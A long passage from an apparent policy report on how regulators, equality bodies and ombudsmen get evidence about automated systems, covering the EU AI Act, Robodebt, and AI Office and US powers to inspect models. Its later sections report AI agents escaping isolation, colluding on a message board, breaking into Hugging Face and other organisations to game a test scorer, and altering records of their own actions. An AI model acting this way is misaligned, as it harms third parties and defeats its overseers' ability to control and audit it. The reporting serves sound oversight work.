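The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) objected to the new route while it was still a proposal. Its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), a letter to the Irish government, warned that the market surveillance authority would become a gatekeeper, able to delay requests, refuse them or filter what it passed on, and that it might not have enough staff to handle the requests. IHREC also feared that a duty to assist the authority would weaken equality bodies' independence. It reported that Equinet and ENNHRI, the European network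 of national human rights institutions, shared its concerns, and it asked the government to defend direct access to companies.

The EU said the change was meant to clarify who can use Article 77 and to strengthen cooperation between the two kinds of authority. There are also practical arguments for it. A market surveillance authority may already hold the file, and it has inspectors and sanctions that many equality bodies lack. A small equality body writing to a software company in another country might get no reply. Companies would also avoid answering the same questions from several bodies. In its letter, IHREC describes duplicate requests as a real risk in a country with nine listed bodies. It proposes a single national gateway for notifications and cooperation, but not as a replacement for direct access.

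The adopted text addresses part of the objection. Equality bodies keep any power that other laws give them to demand information directly from companies, and the market surveillance authority has a duty to grant access. IHREC welcomed the removal of the restriction to Annex III. It also got much of what it wanted on registration. The Commission had proposed that providers who consider their system exempt from the high-risk rules should no longer have to register it in a public database, but the European Union kept the duty and shortened the form. *European policy guidelines on AI and algorithm-driven discrimination* (Shrishak and Pénicaud, 2025) recommends that equality bodies use such databases to find out where AI is in use.

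Delay remains a risk because Article 77 uses the phrase "without undue delay" instead of setting a number of days. It also has no procedure for a body that disagrees with a refusal. How much this matters depends on national law. If an authority is slow, the French Defender of Rights can use its own powers instead. A body that cannot compel companies to answer depends entirely on the authority, so the late transposition of the equality directives is more serious than it would have been under the original Article 77.

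Getting documents may take even more steps in a case like the one about Facebook's job adverts. The amended Act puts AI systems that form part of a very large online platform under the exclusive supervision of the Commission's AI Office, so a Dutch or French equality body would presumably have to get its documents from that office, and the Act does not explain how.

### Files that do not exist yet

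For now, equality bodies can get little through Article 77, because the European Union postponed the main duties for systems in Annex III, including the duty to write technical documentation, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules that define which systems are high-risk also take effect then. Until that date, a company could argue that equality bodies cannot ask for testing either, because that right covers only high-risk systems.

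If a company puts a recruitment tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but tools that only private employers use have no such deadline. An equality body investigating one of these tools in 2029 might find that its maker never had to prepare a file.

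The Omnibus could also make some of the best evidence unavailable to equality bodies. Measuring whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic group requires knowing the ethnicity of the people it assessed, and companies often avoid collecting such data. The amended Act lets providers and deployers process it when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But they must not pass it to other parties, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends. If an equality body asked to check a company's calculations, the company could cite these conditions and provide only a summary of the bias it found, unless national law gave the body a separate right to the data.

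Equality bodies can still use what they receive to shift the burden of proof. A file that reports a higher error rate for women may supply the initial facts that a complainant lacks. An empty file is harder to use, because the *Meister* judgment lets a court take into account a refusal to disclose, and a company has not refused to disclose a document it never had to write.

### Proposals for a right to test

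The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states and separate from the EU, has suggested going further. In paragraph 19 of its *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2026), it asks governments to consider giving equality bodies, human rights institutions and ombudspersons a right to obtain information and test AI systems to establish whether discrimination has occurred. Paragraph 19 has none of the conditions in Article 77, under which an equality body has to ask another authority to organise a test, and can do so only for a high-risk system and only after the documents have proved insufficient. But the recommendation is not binding, and asking governments only to "consider" such a right is weak wording even for a text of this kind.

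For a recruitment tool, a right to test could be more useful than a right to documents. The equality body could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a name, as Gao and colleagues did, but use the employer's own tool and instructions. The test would then include the kind of realistic detail that Karvonen and Marks found exposed hidden gaps. Black-box access would be enough if the employer let the body use the live configuration and did not alter it for the test. The body would also need enough pairs to tell a real gap from chance.

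The Council of Europe recommendation also calls on states to apply or consider rules that shift the burden of proof, notably where someone alleges that a company took no measures to prevent bias, and where a company has failed to meet a duty to disclose information. Under such a rule, breaching a disclosure duty could be enough to make the company prove that it did not discriminate, whereas the *Meister* judgment treats a refusal to disclose as one fact among others. That would help most in countries that impose a clear duty to keep and share records. The recommendation calls for this duty too, and the records it covers include information on how a system functions, its decision criteria and the data behind it.

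Caseworkers also need to know how to use these powers. On 15 April 2026, staff from equality bodies and human rights institutions met in Brussels to test a draft method for investigating algorithmic discrimination, described in the Council of Europe's *New tool to tackle algorithmic discrimination* (2026). The method guides caseworkers in working out whether a complaint involves AI, investigating it and choosing a remedy. The equality bodies of Belgium, Finland and Portugal are partners in the project, and the organisers planned to publish the final version in September 2026.

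## What ombudsmen have found out about automated decisions

An ombudsman can investigate almost any case in which a public body may have treated people unfairly or unlawfully. That covers much of what governments do with automated systems, including calculating benefits and collecting debts. An equality body can investigate only if there is some link to discrimination, and a data protection authority only if there is a link to personal data.

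### How an ombudsman's inquiry works

Most inquiries start with a complaint. If many people report the same problem, an ombudsman can also investigate the system behind it without waiting for another complaint, which Australians call an "own motion" investigation. The ombudsman gathers documents and explanations, usually shows the public body a draft, and then publishes findings and recommendations. A public body that rejects them may have to defend itself in parliament or the press.

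An ombudsman can have much stronger powers to collect evidence than to act on it. According to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues*, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees federal departments, has long had three ways to get information. The office can request it under section 8 of the Ombudsman Act, with no penalty for an incomplete answer. It can also serve a notice under section 9 requiring a person to provide information, produce documents or answer questions, and refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence. Under section 14, its staff can enter premises and inspect documents there.

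Private suppliers are harder for an ombudsman to reach. The ombudsman can send a formal notice to a person with relevant information, which on its face could include a software company's engineer. The right of entry covers departments, agencies and companies that provide services for the government, but probably not a firm that only sold a department its software. Recommendations normally go to the public body, which may be unable to change a product it bought.

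### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The department compared these reports with annual figures from the tax office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department spread a person's annual income evenly over the fortnights and treated any excess over the reported amount as a sign of undeclared earnings.

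Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. Her annual income was $13,000, an average of $500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. By this calculation, she had concealed $500 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits.

The department asked people to explain such discrepancies. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the annual total, it used the average to calculate a debt. Staff had previously asked employers for payroll records before resorting to averages, but now recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes from six years earlier. The department expected to make about 783,000 of these checks in 2016–17, compared with about 20,000 a year under the old process, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), a report by Richard Glenn, then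 the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman.

### What the Ombudsman concluded in 2017

The Ombudsman's office received 331 complaints about the system between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. In December 2016 its staff asked Human Services for ministerial briefings and for documents on how the system might affect the accuracy of debts. In January they watched a demonstration, asked which legal provision allowed averaging, and opened an own motion investigation.

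After the Ombudsman's office raised concerns during its investigation, Human Services stopped automatically adding a 10% recovery fee to the debts of people who responded to the department. Glenn's report, published in April 2017, made eight recommendations, including that letters explain averaging and that the department get income records from employers or banks when people had reasonably tried and failed to get them.

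Glenn was also satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS". This was a low standard, because a debt calculated from an annual average can match all the information a department holds and still be wrong. Five people whose cases he described were first told they owed a total of $16,211, which fell to $1,210 after reassessment.

Those five had all complained, so their cases do not show how common such errors were. Human Services did not know either, and told Glenn that it had never modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low. He suggested that the department test a sizeable sample, but his office could have asked for the records and recalculated some debts itself. Instead, he relied partly on the fact that about 20% of the people contacted turned out to have no debt, about the same share as under the old process. That figure counted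 only people who had provided an explanation, so it could not reveal errors in the debts of people who never replied.

Glenn's report also gave no clear verdict on whether averaging was lawful. Louise Macleod, a senior official in his office, had concerns about averaging but could not persuade him to include them, according to The Canberra Times' *Department misled independent watchdog on robodebt*.

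The robodebt scheme continued, and in April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the eight recommendations. That September, the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to AAP's *Stronger watchdog powers to prevent robodebt repeat*.

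### What the departments held back

A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The Senate committee quotes its finding that two departments had "acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office". The National Anti-Corruption Commission then investigated six people and reconstructed the events from emails and testimony.

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received internal legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. One of its officials emailed this advice to colleagues on 15 January 2017, the day before they met the Ombudsman's staff. The Royal Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at that meeting, did not tell the investigators about the advice.

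On the day of the meeting, the department asked one of its lawyers for new advice. She later testified that a colleague had told her the department needed some legal justification. Eight days after the meeting, she advised that averaging could be lawful as a last resort, but said she had no details of the data or the period in question. The Royal Commission found that this advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

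Social Services left the 2014 advice out of its first response to the Ombudsman. When the Ombudsman's office asked again, the department supplied both the old advice and the new, and said the plan had changed since 2014. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Wilson knew this explanation was misleading. According to the Royal Commission, officials had also deliberately withheld the instructions behind the 2014 advice, which would have shown that the explanation was false.

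Human Services tried to influence the report. One official noticed that the Ombudsman's staff were short of time and wrote that the department could "effectively co-write the report" by supplying text for them to copy. Another wanted to "take out problem areas", particularly on accuracy and fairness. After one meeting, the department's list of items to provide included any legal advice it "thinks would be useful". Macleod first saw some of the withheld documents at the Royal Commission. According to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023), she testified that if her office had received the legal advice in 2017, the Ombudsman would have publicly called on the government to scrap the scheme.

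The departments' deception only partly explains the failure. The Ombudsman's office never served a formal notice, so the penalties for refusing one did not apply to officials who gave incomplete answers. The office also knew that the law assessed income by the fortnight and that the system used averages. The Royal Commission found that Glenn had taken none of the possible steps to settle whether this was legal, and that he should at least have published his office's draft text on the question. *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, in The Canberra Times, reports the Commission's view that the investigation "did more harm than good" because supporters of the scheme could use it to deflect criticism. People generally trust an ombudsman's findings, and that trust helped the government keep an unlawful scheme running.

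Misleading the Ombudsman had few legal consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it did not refer her to prosecutors, because key admissions to its investigators could not be used as evidence in criminal proceedings.

Robodebt's method was simple enough for an honest official to explain. But if a department uses a machine-learning model to select people for checks, its staff may not know why the model selects a particular person. They could answer every question honestly and still be wrong, and an ombudsman who collected only documents and testimony would have no way to tell.

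### New powers and an inquiry into aged care

The Royal Commission recommended that the Ombudsman get better access to departments' records. An Act that does this took effect on 15 February 2025, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*. According to the Senate committee's account of the bill, the Ombudsman's staff can search a department's electronic records remotely and copy what they find, and a department that does not give them reasonable assistance commits an offence. Officials must also use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman, even without a formal notice.

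Departments can refuse remote access if it would pose an unacceptable security risk, but the Ombudsman's staff can then inspect the records in person. The government also expected departments to partition their systems so that investigators could see only relevant material. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, objected that his office must decide what is relevant. His objection is reasonable because a department that decides what counts as relevant can withhold a document without breaking any rule. The committee agreed that the government should consider clarifying that investigators can search independently.

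These powers would have made it much harder to hide the 2014 advice. But they cover only documents and other records, so they are weaker than a right to test systems, which the Council of Europe has asked governments to consider. Two further recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) come closer to such a right. It recommended that departments make the algorithms and business rules behind automated decisions available for independent expert scrutiny, and that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to carry out technical audits of such systems.

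In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital application that the government uses when assessing older people for aged care. Assessors could not change the tool's results, even when they judged them clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The government expects to introduce a review process for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). An ombudsman can identify this kind of problem whether a tool uses a fixed formula or machine learning, because it concerns what staff may do when they disagree with a result. To find out whether the tool's results are usually right, an investigator would have to compare many of them with independent assessments.

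### Finding systems that nobody had listed

Robodebt produced complaints because people received letters demanding money. If a model places someone lower on a waiting list, that person may never learn that a model was involved and so has no reason to complain. The New South Wales Ombudsman therefore tried to find out which automated systems the state's public bodies were using. The resulting report, tabled in March 2024, was the state's first comprehensive attempt to do this and listed 275 systems in use or planned, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW public sector*.

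Only about a quarter of the state's 439 public bodies took part in the survey, Cyber Daily reported. If the rest used automation as much as those that responded, the total would be about 1,100 systems. The researchers also searched government websites, procurement records and other public sources and found 702 more possible systems. Adding these to the survey's count gives a similar total, 977. Both totals are rough, because some of the 702 may not be automated decision systems, and public bodies with many systems may have been more or less likely to respond.

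The survey was possible partly because the Ombudsman brought in outside expertise by funding a university project, reported in *Automated decision-making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024). Other ombudsmen could copy this arrangement without hiring a permanent technical team. A list of systems gives investigators a starting point, which Xenidis found they often lack in Europe, though it does not establish whether any system is accurate or lawful. The low response rate suggests that a public register should be compulsory. The Ombudsman, Paul Miller, argued that people are entitled to know what part automation played in any decision that materially affected them, according to iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector*.

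### Inquiries into the European Commission's use of AI

The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration in the EU's own institutions. In March 2024 Emily O'Reilly (2024), then Ombudsman, sent the European Commission questions about AI tools it planned to use to analyse public feedback, manage competition cases and handle complaints. Her office also met Commission officials and published a record of their answers, which described the Commission's approach but could not establish whether the tools were accurate. She then suggested that all AI systems supporting the Commission's decisions should produce accurate results, allow it to give reasons for them and remain under effective human oversight, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *European Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability*.

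In a later case, a Polish company that had applied for EU funding complained in October 2025 that outside experts had used third-party AI systems to evaluate its proposal, which it said had made the evaluation unfair. O'Reilly's successor, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in February 2026, as the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning AI use in evaluation of EU funding proposals* (2026) records. The inquiry covered only the rules on experts' use of AI and how open the institutions were about it. The Ombudsman declined to investigate how the agency had evaluated the proposal, because the agency had given "clear and reasonable explanations".

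That may have been the right decision, but it again relied on the institution's own account. In October 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to improve how it records experts' use of AI, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation* (2026). Better records would help any later investigation, because an expert who pastes a proposal into a chatbot may otherwise leave no trace the agency can find.

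Anjinho's office has 75 staff and an annual budget of €15.5 million, according to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*. In 2025 it hired one dedicated AI officer as part of its own move towards using AI. An office this size can ask good questions about many AI systems, but it would need outside help to test even a few.

The European Ombudsman's remit also ends at the EU institutions. The Commission has tasked outside organisations with writing technical standards for AI, so when Ombudsman Anjinho wanted more transparency about that work in November 2026, she had to ask the Commission to secure it (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

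## Government powers to inspect general-purpose AI models

The European Ombudsman oversees how the European Commission uses AI. The Commission oversees companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU, and its powers are much stronger. It can order a company to let inspectors work directly with a model's weights. No law explicitly gives that right to the equality bodies, ombudsmen and data protection authorities described so far. Other governments mostly rely on companies' consent, companies' own reports, or the courts.

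### From documents to weights

The Commission acts through its AI Office and has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It normally starts by requesting documents under Article 91, which covers the documentation the Act requires a company to keep and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. Providers generally have to document how they trained and tested a model. If the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations, its provider must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A company's lawyers may answer for it, as OpenAI's did in Canada, but the company remains fully responsible for incomplete or misleading answers.

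*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office test a model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office can do this if the documents it obtained were not enough to judge compliance. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, without requesting documents first. Such an investigation may follow an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which can issue one by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the testing.

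The article mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but not weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) does cover weights. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). If the purpose of the evaluation justifies it, the Commission can demand the source code, the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. This ability presumably includes reading and changing activations, as Karvonen and Marks did when they shifted a model's representation of race. Inspectors can also get every level of access that the company's employees have. A single decision could therefore combine white-box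 access with much outside-the-box access.

The rules also cover ways a company could grant access and still spoil a test. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. Repeating the hiring study by Gao and colleagues on a single model would take more than three months through an interface limited to 500 questions a day. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record the inspectors' work. Otherwise, the company's staff could read the questions, work out what the inspectors suspected and train the model to give better answers.

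Article 101 sets a maximum fine of 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing documents or model access and for giving misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million, which it might be willing to pay to keep a very damaging fact secret. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls the Act's sharpest instrument. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds a prima facie infringement and a risk of serious damage. But neither Article 91 nor Article 92 lets inspectors search a company's premises.

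Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code, secure whatever it obtains and delete it once it is no longer needed. The Commission may request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising its powers. If it asked for a copy of a company's weights, the company would probably cite that limit and argue that inspectors could do the same work on the company's own machines. The phrase "access to model weights" in the implementing rules could mean either arrangement.

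### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

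Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Because of the question about evaluators, companies may now have to explain to a regulator the terms they agreed in confidence with testing firms.

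Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. Cornelißen reported that in mid-September the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. By October it had demanded information from both companies after several cyberattacks by AI systems, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations.

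Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If the account is right, it is a good argument for compulsory powers, because the companies were cooperating and still left out material the regulator considered necessary.

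The Commission also depends on companies to report incidents. Cornelißen writes that OpenAI filed a report after its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on a May attack on RubyGems, which distributes software packages. Researchers made the attack public in September. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but does not make clear how serious an incident must be.

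None of these steps was an evaluation under Article 92. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic had earlier offered the agency access to a Mythos model, so the testing does not show that the companies were forced to give access. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, which suggests that the Office could carry out only a few deep evaluations at a time. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, Mätzler notes.

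### Models that may be out of reach

Constantin reports that some lawyers doubt the AI Act covers what happened during the companies' tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An agent that escapes from an evaluation may be running on such a model. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has no access at the stage when a dangerous ability is likely to first appear.

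The exclusion should matter less once a company releases the model. The AI Office can then examine the released version, and Article 92 lets the Office ask about the company's internal testing before requesting access. A model that a company uses only for its own research would be harder to inspect. At a special meeting on 9 October 2026, the scientific panel discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

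Models on the market before 2 August 2025 come under the rules only from 2 August 2027 (European Commission, 2025). Leading developers replace their models often, so the delay affects few of the most capable ones. It may matter more for a recruitment firm whose product still runs on an older model.

### The stricter test for source code

Different rules apply to systems built around a model, such as a screening tool. *Article 74* gives national market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data its provider used for training, validation and testing, as far as they need these for their work. They can get source code only if it is necessary for assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and if they have exhausted the tests and checks possible with the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient.

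| | General-purpose models | Systems built on the provider's own model | Other high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | AI Office | AI Office, with exceptions | National market surveillance authority |
| Source code | If appropriate to the evaluation | Two conditions | Two conditions |
| Weights | Named in the implementing rules | Not named | Not named |
| Entry to premises | Not provided for | Yes, in the EU | Yes, under product-safety law |

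An authority checking a screening tool for bias could thus find it harder to get a few thousand lines of ordinary code than the Commission would to get the weights of the underlying model. A plausible reason is that authorities in 27 countries could ask for source code, and secrets could leak from any of them. Commercial value cannot explain the difference, because the weights are usually worth far more than the code.

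EU product-safety law, which the AI Act extends to AI systems, also lets national authorities acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. This power suits a hiring tool well, because an authority could in principle sign up as an ordinary employer and run a paired-CV test without the maker knowing. The maker therefore could not adjust the tool for the test.

If another company's model seems to have caused a problem, the authority can ask the AI Office for help getting information about that model, but it must first show that it made all appropriate efforts to get the information itself. The Office must then enforce access and supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days, under a provision reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

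When one company makes both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office usually supervises the system as well. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the powers that the Office has over such systems but not over a model alone. Officials from the Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company obstructs them. They can also order the company to keep data and documents. A company that resists can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Officials can enter premises only in the EU, the same geographical limit that applies to data protection inspections.

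### American access without published rules

The United States has no federal law like Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing centre, gets access to models through voluntary agreements with companies. Its predecessor announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Both provided access to major new models before and after release.

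An executive order of June 2026 added a "voluntary" framework for giving the government access to models up to 30 days before release. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, and the government sees them before any other trusted partner, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. No public account explains what the access involves, so officials might run a few hundred questions through an ordinary interface or study the model's internals for a month. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported.

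That June, the government also showed that it could restrict access to AI models without the developer's consent. On the 12th, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. He cited national security, and the government and Anthropic disagreed over a suspected flaw in the models' safeguards. Anthropic cut off every customer's access to the models to avoid compliance problems.

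Export controls govern who may receive a technology and do not themselves entitle officials to test a model. Still, a company that has seen the government shut down a competitor's product has a strong reason to agree to a "voluntary" preview. RUSI makes a similar point about the order and the directive, and contrasts them with the EU's approach, whose conditions for access are public. It also identifies a weakness in the EU's approach: developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Because the office can fine them, companies may try to hide flaws from it that they would show to a testing centre without that power.

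Congress could put the terms of access into a public statute. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill from July 2026, is one attempt.

### California's reports and its lawsuit

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, relies on reporting. As enacted in 2025, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment of models they use internally. This internal-use reporting covers some of what the AI Act may miss, because it applies before a model reaches the market.

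Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into another company's servers but hurt nobody, the incident might meet neither condition. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation but does not give the state a right to test a model.

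A lawsuit can give the state more access. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Such a case normally includes discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can demand evidence from the other, including documents, written answers and sworn testimony. State and federal rules also let a party inspect, copy, test or sample electronically stored information. California could therefore ask for the agents' logs, internal messages about the safeguards and perhaps permission to rerun the same model under the same conditions.

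Discovery has already produced material of this kind. In copyright cases brought by news publishers and authors against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company in November 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The AI Act's exclusion for research models would not apply in an American court either. But a judge can refuse disproportionate demands, and protective orders often keep sensitive evidence from the public. The parties may also settle before the state's experts test anything. A state cannot use discovery to look for problems in advance, because it first needs enough evidence of a violation to bring a case.

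### Testing by agreement in Britain and a proposed duty in Australia

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory right to demand access to a model, so developers can legally refuse. Its 30 assessments nevertheless suggest that companies value its expertise or the government's goodwill. They are weaker evidence that the institute would get access when a company had something to hide. Because the institute needs companies to agree again for each new model, it could be cautious about publishing criticism, but engineers may also speak to it more freely than they would to a regulator.

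Australia has proposed making evaluations mandatory after an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age. Under a mandate, companies could not legally refuse a test, but a superficial test could satisfy the law unless it also specified how much access testers get. The regulator would also have to be willing to use its powers, unlike Australia's Ombudsman in the Robodebt case.

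### Deeper access, for other purposes

The Commission has the technical access that rights bodies lack, and its mandate overlaps with theirs. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on fundamental rights that can spread at scale. If hundreds of hiring tools used the same language model and it marked down applicants with certain names, the AI Office could plausibly investigate it with the methods that Karvonen and Marks used. So far, however, it has asked about theft, outside evaluators, monitoring and copyright. The American and British institutes have moved further from such questions, with RUSI describing a shift in focus at both from safety towards national security.

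An equality body has a mandate to help a rejected applicant but no right to examine the model, and it would struggle to get the results of an examination by the AI Office. The market surveillance authority that handles the equality body's Article 77 requests can obtain information about the underlying model from the Office, but only information the Office considers relevant to whether a high-risk system breaks the AI Act's rules.

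Rights bodies also tend to publish more. The Canadian regulators named OpenAI and set out their evidence and reasoning, and ombudsmen rely on published reports for their influence. The AI Office must publish its final decisions about the AI systems it supervises, including the companies' names and any penalties. But neither Article 101 nor the implementing rules oblige it to publish an evaluation of a model, or even a fine on its provider. A provider facing a fine can have outside lawyers and technical experts read the Commission's file, but people harmed by the model have no such right.

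## Outside evaluators admitted by AI companies

Private evaluators depend on what a company agrees to show them. The inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face illustrates this, because the investigators described their working conditions as well as their findings.

### Six days at OpenAI

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Some of them ended up attacking Hugging Face. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

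Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the prescribed way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the automated scorer, and the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how that scorer worked. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the others.

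The investigators had the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Their access was mostly outside-the-box, because they studied records of the models rather than the models themselves. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models on the evidence. OpenAI also raised the speed limit on those models tenfold at the team's request. The investigators depended on the company's goodwill for this, whereas the European Commission can demand a minimum speed when it tests a model.

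OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It first supplied about 80 transcripts it had selected, then added about 200 more, and handed over the full message board only late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back.

On the second visit they checked how complete their evidence was. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the investigators' transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then offered a third visit and about 1,200 transcripts, which it had picked with a simple search for agents that used the board. This time the investigators could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent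 in their collection.

Other investigators could use this check wherever two records of the same events exist. Someone who receives only one set of documents from a company or government department usually cannot tell what is missing. Here the investigators could tell from the message board that most of the attackers' transcripts were missing, and they could prove it with a sample of 15. The extra data also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had altered parts of the record of their own actions, which affected about 7% of the transcripts.

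### What the investigators could not examine

The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The question is fair, and the share of impossible tasks suggests that the test did contribute, but the answer could shift some of the blame away from the models.

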